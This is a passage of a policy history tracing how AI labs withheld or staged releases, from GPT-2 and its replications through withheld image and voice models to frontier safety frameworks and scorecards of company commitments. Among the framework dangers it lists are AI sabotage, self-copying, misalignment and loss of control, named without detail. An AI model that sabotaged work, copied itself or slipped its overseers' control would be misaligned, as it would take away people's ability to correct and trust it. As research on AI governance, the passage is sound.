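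Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detectors. The Grover team concluded that researchers should publish such models, since anyone defending against a strong generator would want a copy of it. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it". Even so, the team gave its largest generator only to researchers who asked by email, because immediate publication might "rub people the wrong way". Zellers vetted applicants lightly, by searching for their names on Google.

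Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, publicly wavered over whether to release his model. In posts on 6 June, Leahy (2019) announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes about 200 hours of work, at most 800 euros of his own money and a lot of free computing power from Google. Leahy told Shevlane that the computing power was worth around $43,000.

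Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Clark and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 talked to him for an hour, which softened his view of them but left him inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of superintelligent AI, then conceded to him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that researchers should get used to giving each other time over a release before somebody built something dangerous. That persuaded Leahy, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

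The sacrifice was smaller than it looked. In *Addendum*, posted the same day, Leahy reported that his model was far weaker than the original, with a perplexity of 109 on one test where GPT-2 scored 8.6. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version, though he thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better model. A commenter in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the gesture "purely symbolic". Leahy had also published a model slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then. Still, he originally offered to listen before he knew how weak the big model was.

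NVIDIA, the chip maker, trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. It published the code, which *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes, but withheld the model. Cameron told Shevlane that NVIDIA was avoiding bad press, but that is an OpenAI employee's account of another company's motives. The choice was commercially easy, because code that trains huge models on NVIDIA's chips helps sell those chips much more than the finished model does. Withholding the model did little to limit who could have one like it, because anyone with enough chips could use the code to train their own.

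### Developers that published

On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released a full-sized model to the public. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000, and argued that plenty of others could do the same if two students with no experience of language models could. They agreed with the Grover team that large models were the best tool for catching machine-written text. They had built their model by adapting Grover's published code, so the Grover team's partial release, which was meant to respect OpenAI's delay, helped to end that delay.

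Google had again supplied free computing power. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the Google team wanted the students to release the model quietly, because it feared headlines about Google handing out "dangerous compute". Shevlane thinks Google's motive for supplying the computing power was largely commercial. Programs for training large models are tied to particular chips, and each replication on Google's chips made it easier for the next customer to rent them.

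In September, Salesforce published CTRL, a model that lets the user choose the kind of text it writes (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). Shevlane points out that the options included the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. One reason people had given for thinking GPT-2 harmless was that it was hard to steer, and that reason didn't apply to CTRL. Salesforce argued that other scientists needed the model to check its results, that defenders needed it to study misuse, and that voluntary moratoriums among scientists don't work.

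Salesforce also said that it had sought review from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and that these experts drew on "a broad set of values from across society". Shevlane, who looked into the review, calls this engagement with society "theatrical rather than substantive". Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had supplied a list of questions, such as why the researchers might, a year later, regret publishing. Salesforce answered them in private with its in-house ethics team and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The Partnership's member organisations took no part, and its staff never recommended release.

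### Precaution or publicity

In February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model, without taking a position on whether it should have. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before academics could, which led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse." It had also published a bulleted list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. EFF objected to the term "responsible disclosure" as well, which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. But nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake news by a certain date, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing.

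Over the next nine months, OpenAI addressed some of these complaints. It set out a sequence of releases, gave the larger models to selected researchers, and eventually published everything it had promised. It made only small concessions on academic access. Zellers told Shevlane that the access OpenAI offered his university was too restricted for useful research, and this was one reason his group built Grover. If OpenAI had offered more access, the group might not have built Grover, whose code the Brown students later used.

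Opinion outside OpenAI was mixed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

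Many researchers thought the staged release was a stunt. OpenAI was raising money in 2019 and moving away from being a non-profit, so it had something to gain. Shevlane suggests that the anger came from competition for credit. A lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it new, and academics, who already thought company labs took too much credit, heard a boast. On this account, even a sincere warning would have sounded like advertising to the people best able to judge it.

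### What the followers copied

The first three of the six questions have unusually clear answers in 2019, because Hugging Face and AI21 said outright that they were following OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. Public methods and increasingly available computing power were a common cause of the many similar models that appeared, but they don't explain why developers withheld them. Publishing models in full was normal, as Google had done with BERT, the leading language model of 2018.

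OpenAI does only moderately well on substance. It published weaker evidence of danger in February than the Grover team did in May. It lost goodwill among researchers but no sales, because it had no commercial product until 2020. Four outside groups studied the larger models, but OpenAI chose the groups and approved their projects. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, partly because testers may worry about losing access if they report something unflattering.

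None of the followers is a good example of hollow copying. Most of those that held back made no strong claims about danger, and some denied there was any. They copied a limit on model size, which any outsider could check. Research on the chemical industry would have predicted the opposite, that safety language would spread but measurable limits would not. However, the limit required little sacrifice, and everyone expected it to last a few months. Salesforce comes closer to the prediction because it adopted the language of ethical release and a review procedure without withholding its model, CTRL. But it released CTRL openly and argued for doing so, so nobody could have mistaken it for a withheld model.

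Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months. Such a delay is useful if researchers use the time well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

The effect on companies' publicity may have lasted longer. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics", so companies releasing powerful language models now had to expect questions about misuse. Shevlane adds that companies, unlike universities, have managers who can block a release and press officers who worry about one. In January 2019, Cameron had been sure that Google would never try anything like OpenAI's approach. A year later, Google announced a chatbot called Meena but withheld the model, citing safety and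 bias.

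## Dialogue, image and voice models withheld over misuse, 2020 to 2024

Google's reason for withholding Meena soon became common. Between 2020 and 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft fully or partly withheld eight new models that could hold conversations, generate images or imitate voices, citing much the same risks. Quotations in the table are from the developers.

| Model | Stated reason | Published evidence of harm | Who had access | How long the limit lasted, and what ended it |
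|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google, January 2020) | "tackling safety and bias" | None; tests covered only the quality of conversation | Nobody outside Google | No release under that name; it became LaMDA |
| LaMDA (Google, May 2021) | "working to ensure we minimize such risks" | Ratings of unsafe replies | Google staff, then small groups of US users | 15 months to a guided demo; Google announced Bard after ChatGPT's success |
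| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | To learn its "capabilities and limitations" | Rate of images that broke the rules | 200 people, then a growing waiting list | Under six months; OpenAI credited better filters |
| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | "potential risks of misuse" | Small internal tests for bias | Nobody outside Google | About six months to a narrow demo, a year to a cloud service |
| Parti (Google, June 2022) | No release "without further safeguards in place" | A description of stereotyped images | Nobody outside Google | No known release |
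| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | "potential risks of misuse" | None | Nobody outside Meta | No end date given |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | "potential for synthetic voice misuse" | None | A few partners; preset voices on general sale | Still limited in June 2024 |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | "potential risks in the misuse of the model" | None | Nobody outside Microsoft | No release planned |

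### Google's chatbots

Google's Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, scored 79 percent when people judged whether its replies made sense and fitted the conversation, against 86 percent for humans. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, announced that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo", though it might release the model within months to help other researchers. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) included sample conversations and technical details. But the announcement gave no figures on how often Meena produced something offensive or biased.

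Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023, is the best account of what happened inside Google. It suggests that Google did not get the idea of withholding its chatbot Meena from OpenAI. Meena's developers were following OpenAI's example when they asked to release it, if only in a limited form. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, executives refused because the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, which Google had adopted in 2018, before GPT-2. Google could have copied OpenAI, which had finished releasing GPT-2 less than three months before Meena was announced. The announcement compared Meena with GPT-2 and thanked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for comments on a draft of the paper.

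Google, like any large company with a chatbot, also had reason to fear a repeat of Microsoft's Tay, regardless of what OpenAI did. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within hours the chatbot was producing racist and misogynistic abuse, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

Meena's developers gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which it spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google published evidence about its safety in January 2022, in the paper *LaMDA* (2022). It had paid people to hold 8,000 conversations with the model, including some in which they deliberately tried to provoke it. Other workers then judged each reply against a list of safety rules. Training on these judgements made LaMDA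 safer, but making the model bigger without this training barely helped. The trained version was still well behind the human workers on safety.

This was much better evidence than Google had offered for Meena, but it covered only some of the dangers. The researchers didn't measure impersonation or misinformation, though they warned that people could use such a model for both. They also combined every kind of unsafe reply into one score, which they called a key limitation.

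According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, the company considered a release in May 2022 but dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused an internal row. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that in August Google began offering guided demos to small groups of American Android users. Meta had opened its own chatbot earlier that month, according to The Verge's *Google has opened up the waitlist*.

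OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 increased the pressure on rivals to release their own chatbots. Google held back at first. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, told staff that it had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. On 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the same technology. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

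Google also seems to have relaxed the standard that had kept it from releasing Meena. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a meeting where the company's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, discussed how to speed up releases. Products would still need to score 100 percent on child safety, but on fairness "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Google took the original standard seriously. It kept to it for about three years, and two of LaMDA's main developers left in 2021 because they couldn't release the chatbot to the public. But the standard lasted only until a competitor put Google at a disadvantage for keeping it.

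The chatbot case has little to do with copying, since one company made both decisions and had its own earlier reasons. On substance, Google went from offering no evidence to offering fairly good evidence, but no independent tester could check it. It is hard to tell how much Google sacrificed by holding LaMDA back. It gave up a lead in chatbots, but executives also worried that a public failure would hurt search advertising, so withholding the model may have looked to them like the profitable choice. Search advertising brought in most of the parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022.

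### Image generators before Stable Diffusion

OpenAI restricted access to DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, but never fully withheld it. In April 2022 it gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users and put everyone else on a waiting list. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week.

Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's system had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations. That is fewer than two confirmed violations in every 10,000 images downloaded or shared. This rate is reassuring about the preview but is weaker evidence about the model, because OpenAI had chosen the first users, filtered their requests and asked them not to share realistic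 pictures of faces. It also excludes violations the system failed to flag.

Google announced Imagen in May and gave nobody outside the company access. Google reported that human raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 in side-by-side comparisons, and that Imagen did better on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones (7.27 against 10.39, where lower is better). Google Research's *Imagen* explains that part of the training data came from a collection known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small internal tests, the model tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. Google left a fuller study of these biases to later work.

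A sceptic might say that this let Google claim the better model without allowing anyone to check. Google published its method and a set of test prompts, but outsiders could hardly verify its side-by-side results without the model. They couldn't check the bias either. Google acknowledged the value of "external auditing" and promised to explore how to allow it without giving unrestricted access.

Parti followed in June. Google Research declined to release the model "without further safeguards in place", a phrase it had used for Imagen, and added a warning about deepfakes, realistic fake pictures of real people. The ties between the two teams explain the repetition. Both teams thanked Kathy Meier-Hellstern, Austin Tarango and Sarah Laszlo, whom the Imagen team credited with help on responsible AI practices. The Imagen team had also shared nearly complete results with the Parti team before publishing.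 Because both announcements came from one company, the repeated wording is not evidence that rivals copy each other.

There is little sign that Google copied OpenAI. Google knew about DALL-E 2, since it called the model "concurrent" work and thanked its developers for samples. But it chose a stricter limit, and its explanation focused on biased training data, while OpenAI's was about learning from users. In 2020, Google had already refused to release a chatbot because of concerns about bias.

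### What Stable Diffusion changed

On 22 August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, so anyone could download it, run it without joining a waiting list, and switch off its safety filter. After that, OpenAI and Google could still prevent misuse of their own models, but they could do little to limit access to image generation in general.

OpenAI removed DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*, 2022), 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and didn't mention a competitor. VentureBeat did mention one, reporting that a Stability AI executive had written that day of "putting the open back in AI".

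Competition probably hastened the last step, but OpenAI had begun a large expansion of access a month before Stable Diffusion's open release. On 20 July, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that OpenAI would invite a million people over the coming weeks and sell extra images at $15 for 115 requests. At the May rate of 1,000 people a week, a million invitations would have taken 19 years. Selling images gave OpenAI a commercial reason to grow, in addition to its increased confidence in its filters.

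Google reacted far more slowly. In November 2022 it announced a narrow Imagen demo for designing toy cities and monsters, and in May 2023 it opened the model to selected cloud customers. If Stable Diffusion had removed Google's reason for caution, Imagen should have opened at about the same time as DALL-E 2. Google had said it was waiting for safeguards, and the cloud version had safety filters, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. Google's conduct fits its stated reason fairly well, although a company worried about its reputation would have behaved much the same.

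In the image case, OpenAI's safety claims had more substance than Google's. OpenAI reported figures from actual use, though its own staff counted the violations. It also published a system card on the model's risks and safeguards, changed its filters as it learned, and gave up several months of faster growth. Google offered weaker evidence and no outside access, but it disclosed unflattering facts about its training data that it could have left out.

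### Imitating a voice from a few seconds of speech

Microsoft was the first to withhold a voice model. When Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that Microsoft had kept its earlier model, VALL-E, from the public because people could misuse it to simulate someone's voice. Meta's researchers knew VALL-E well, since they had compared the two models at reading text aloud and found a word error rate of 1.9 percent for Voicebox and 5.9 percent for VALL-E.

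Voicebox could imitate the sound of a two-second recording. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) mentions the risk of misuse only in general terms and reports no test of it, such as whether the model could fool a bank or a relative. Meta did build a detector that could tell Voicebox recordings from real speech. The technical paper, *Voicebox* (2023), thanks colleagues for discussing "the responsible AI studies" and for reviews, so some internal checking took place, but the acknowledgment doesn't include their findings.

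The decision still has some weight because Meta usually gains from sharing its research and gave up some of that benefit here. The Stack contrasted the decision with Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and with the company's release of its LLaMA language models four months earlier.

Among the voice models, Voice Engine's safety claims have the most substance. OpenAI built the model, which needs a 15-second recording to imitate a voice, in late 2022, before VALL-E or Voicebox appeared. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) reports that the company showed the technology to policymakers from the summer of 2023, used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September, and in November sold developers access to six preset voices recorded with actors. The public announcement in March 2024 therefore described limits that were already in place.

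Under the terms in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI monitored use and added a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the recording's origin. It also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identity. These measures are more specific than anything Meta or Microsoft offered, though OpenAI reported no monitoring results and named no outside auditor.

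The announcement was also partly an advertisement, and OpenAI made little effort to hide this. It said it hoped the preview "underscores its potential" and described five partners' uses, including one in which doctors restored a young patient's lost voice. Still, OpenAI gave up some business by withholding the model. It was already earning money from the preset voices, but it was turning away customers who wanted to copy a particular voice, a service that the start-up ElevenLabs had been selling since 2023.

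OpenAI had reasons for caution that didn't depend on Meta. It mentioned the coming elections and its voluntary commitments on AI safety. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted that in February 2024 the US communications regulator had made AI-generated voices in automated phone calls illegal. That decision came too late to explain OpenAI's original limits, but it made a wider release less attractive.

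*VALL-E 2* (2024) claims that Microsoft's speech model of the same name reached human parity on two standard speech datasets. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes the model as "purely a research project" and says that real-world use would require the speaker's approval and a way to detect artificial speech. The statement also invites readers to report abuse of VALL-E 2, although the public has no access to it. This invitation is most likely standard text that Microsoft attaches to such projects.

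Meta is the most likely of the three companies to have followed a rival, but the case for this is weak. All three had models that could imitate a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio, and the danger of impersonation is obvious enough that each could have recognized it on its own. The same danger explains Microsoft's second decision to withhold a model as well as it explains the first.

### A convention of research papers

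The companies used very similar wording. Google cited "potential risks of misuse" for Imagen in 2022, Meta used the same phrase for Voicebox a year later, and Microsoft wrote of "potential risks in the misuse of the model". Google, Meta and OpenAI each said they were withholding a model "at this time".

These phrases are too ordinary to prove copying, and no distinctive term or unusual list of dangers appears. The sections they appear in also have stock titles, such as "Limitations and Societal Impact", "Responsibility and broader impact" and "Ethics Statement". In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Researchers who write such sections for each paper and read those of their peers will soon use similar language.

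Convention explains the wording of labs' warnings better than it explains their decisions to withhold or release models. Researchers can list a model's risks and then publish it, as Salesforce did with CTRL in 2019. Google still warned of "misapplication, misuse, and unintended or unforeseen consequences" when it was selling Imagen to developers. Because the same language accompanies both withheld and released models, readers can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous a lab thinks a particular model is.

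Journalists made the resemblance look stronger. The Verge ran a short item titled *Meta says its new speech-generating AI model is too dangerous*, but Meta's announcement never said that. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* had a similar headline about VALL-E 2, and the press had treated GPT-2 the same way. Anyone who read only the headlines would conclude that each lab had called its model too dangerous to release, but none of these companies had used those words.

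### Reputation, unfinished products and research demos

Reputation is the best supported of the other explanations, because Google's own managers offered it. It also helps explain why small companies were often bolder. Stability AI had no search business to protect, and the two researchers who left Google released a chatbot through their own start-up. Meta's public chatbot is an exception, so size alone didn't determine which companies released their models. Concern for reputation can also protect the public, since a chatbot that offends people with racist remarks embarrasses its maker. But it gives less protection against phone fraud using a cloned voice, because the call may never be traced to whoever trained the model.

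There is less direct evidence of legal worries. Google mentioned the people whose likenesses might appear in Parti's pictures, and Imagen's training data was an obvious liability, but neither announcement gives the law as a reason for withholding the model.

Some of the models also weren't ready. Google called the system in its 2022 paper "not the final version of LaMDA", and later tools based on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. A spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for people to use every day. A chatbot's readiness overlaps with its safety, though, because training it to avoid harmful answers is part of finishing it.

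Microsoft's description of VALL-E 2 as a research project is probably enough to explain why it withheld the model. Companies publish many research models that they never intend to sell, and they lose almost nothing by withholding one. The risks Microsoft listed may be real, but it had no product planned and would probably have withheld the model anyway.

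## Frontier safety frameworks and how they spread, 2023 to 2026

In a *frontier safety framework*, a lab states which dangerous abilities, if found in testing, will oblige it to add safeguards or stop. It might promise, for example, to have certain protections in place before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. These commitments apply to future models, whereas the warnings developers gave when they withheld image and voice models each covered only one model. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, enough to compare what each one took from the others and what it left out.

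### From one policy to twelve

The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first lab to adopt one, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Anthropic believes that its policy encouraged those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the dates fit. The labs' similar lists of dangers are weaker evidence of copying than they look, because all three had signed an older list. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies pledged to test their models for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, for hacking ability and for the capacity to copy themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*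 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the pledge. Anthropic added a rule connecting the results of such tests to an obligation. The other two labs adopted the same kind of rule, though they could have taken it from METR.

Governments then spread the idea to the rest of the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI all published at about that time. The deadline is enough to explain the timing, but not the design of the new frameworks. GovAI reports that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

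Six of the sixteen signatories had not delivered a framework for severe risks by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, records Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The four that published nothing had made a safety claim with very little behind it, but a company that signs at a government's invitation isn't necessarily copying a rival.

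OpenAI acknowledges some of its borrowing in two footnotes to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It notes that its new internal reports, one on a model's abilities and one on its safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It also says that Meta's framework, then about two months old, helped shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI, an early adopter of such frameworks, therefore learned from Meta, a late one, and it borrowed working procedures as well as vocabulary.

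### What the followers left out

For METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the organisation checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| A way to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
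| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing for a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The three earliest frameworks contain all nine elements. Of the nine later frameworks, only those from Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, do. Every company promised some accountability and a way to revise its policy, which it can do without ever delaying a product. Fewer said when they would stop developing a model or committed to finding out everything it could do, a pattern one would expect from research on the chemical industry.

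Some of the omissions may be innocent. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields rather than only catastrophic risks, and a company whose models are well behind the best has less reason to say when it would stop building them. That explanation doesn't apply to xAI, which competes with the leading labs.

The labs' thresholds look alike. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help to "novice" actors, which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades OpenAI used in its first framework.

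Small differences in wording can matter more than the similarities between frameworks. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so its threshold doesn't change when a rival releases a dangerous model. Meta's threshold could rise after such a release, because Meta asks whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If other labs' models already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique.

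Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, and xAI rely on numerical scores more than most companies, which should make their thresholds easier to check. But crossing a threshold also needs to have a consequence, and expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also found no oversight body at xAI. METR had counted accountability as present in xAI's framework, but its table records only whether a company addresses a subject, not how well.

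The labs differ most in who decides and who checks. In the last two columns of the table below, the entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported.

| Lab | Main dangers covered | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Yearly review of procedure; review of risk reports in some cases |
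| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Tests of some models "when available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Unclear | No audit |
| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | The company, with no board power over release | No audit |
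| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No defined authority | No audit |

None of the five gives an outsider the power to stop a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes furthest. It requires the company to commission an outside review when a risk report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

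### Scoring the White House commitments

A well-written framework may still have little effect on what a lab does. The White House commitments are a better test because sixteen companies signed nearly the same text. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The September version differed only in covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The original covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it would have required little of companies behind the leaders.

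Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the pledge. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions about whether the company empowered its safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. The researchers then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

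The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3.

Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate either passed automatically. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. At least ten scored zero, and the average was either 17 or 23 percent, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting scores for Palantir is right. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger listed in the pledge.

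A few companies claimed credit that the researchers did not give them. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta cited public material about its models as evidence that it had met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. Both companies had done something close to what they promised, and a reader of their own accounts could easily have missed the difference.

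The scores depend on disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets no credit. They also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because a company would earn the same points for a practice it adopted years before the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments.

### Do latecomers score lower?

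Companies that signed later did have lower scores.

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 36.7–83.3% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 36.7–53.3% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | |

The first two groups signed two months apart, and both had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so timing can hardly explain the gap between them. Apple had only about five months. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the pledge better.

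Inflection's score suggests that the kind of company that signed matters more than the date, as it did among the electric utilities that joined Climate Challenge. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the September group.

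The grades for safety frameworks fit the pattern more closely. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Anthropic's framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The five labs first published their frameworks in the same order, if Meta and xAI count as tied. If grades were unrelated to publication dates, the chance of this match would be about one in sixty.

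Dates may not be the cause here either. The early labs have had longer to revise their work, and the same five come in the same order in the index's overall ranking, so the reviewers may be reacting to the company as much as to its framework. Latecomers can also improve. Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall between the winter and summer editions, and reviewers praised how it works out the way an attack might unfold. Of the four companies with no framework, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

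The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it let each reviewer decide which evidence mattered most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies with open weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may be fair for some of the grades, but Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

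SaferAI, another non-profit, also rates labs' frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, but its own reviewers assign the grades. Any agreement between the two organisations' rankings should therefore count for less than two independent findings.

### Permission to match a careless rival

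Several labs also say in their frameworks that they may lower their safeguards if a competitor operates without them. This allows a lab to follow a rival in being less cautious.

Anthropic's first policy contained a narrow exception, which GovAI traces to a passage that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception considerably in October 2024. The new version said Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then also put significant effort into urging the US government to act.

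OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases or develops a model with what OpenAI calls High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may then reduce its own safeguards under three conditions:

- it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
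- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI probably knew about Anthropic's clause, because the internal reports that OpenAI credits to Anthropic first appeared in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which contained the broadened exception. That doesn't prove that OpenAI copied the exception, since both labs faced the same competitors and could have had the same worry. OpenAI's conditions are stricter in one way, because Anthropic had said nothing about staying ahead of the careless rival.

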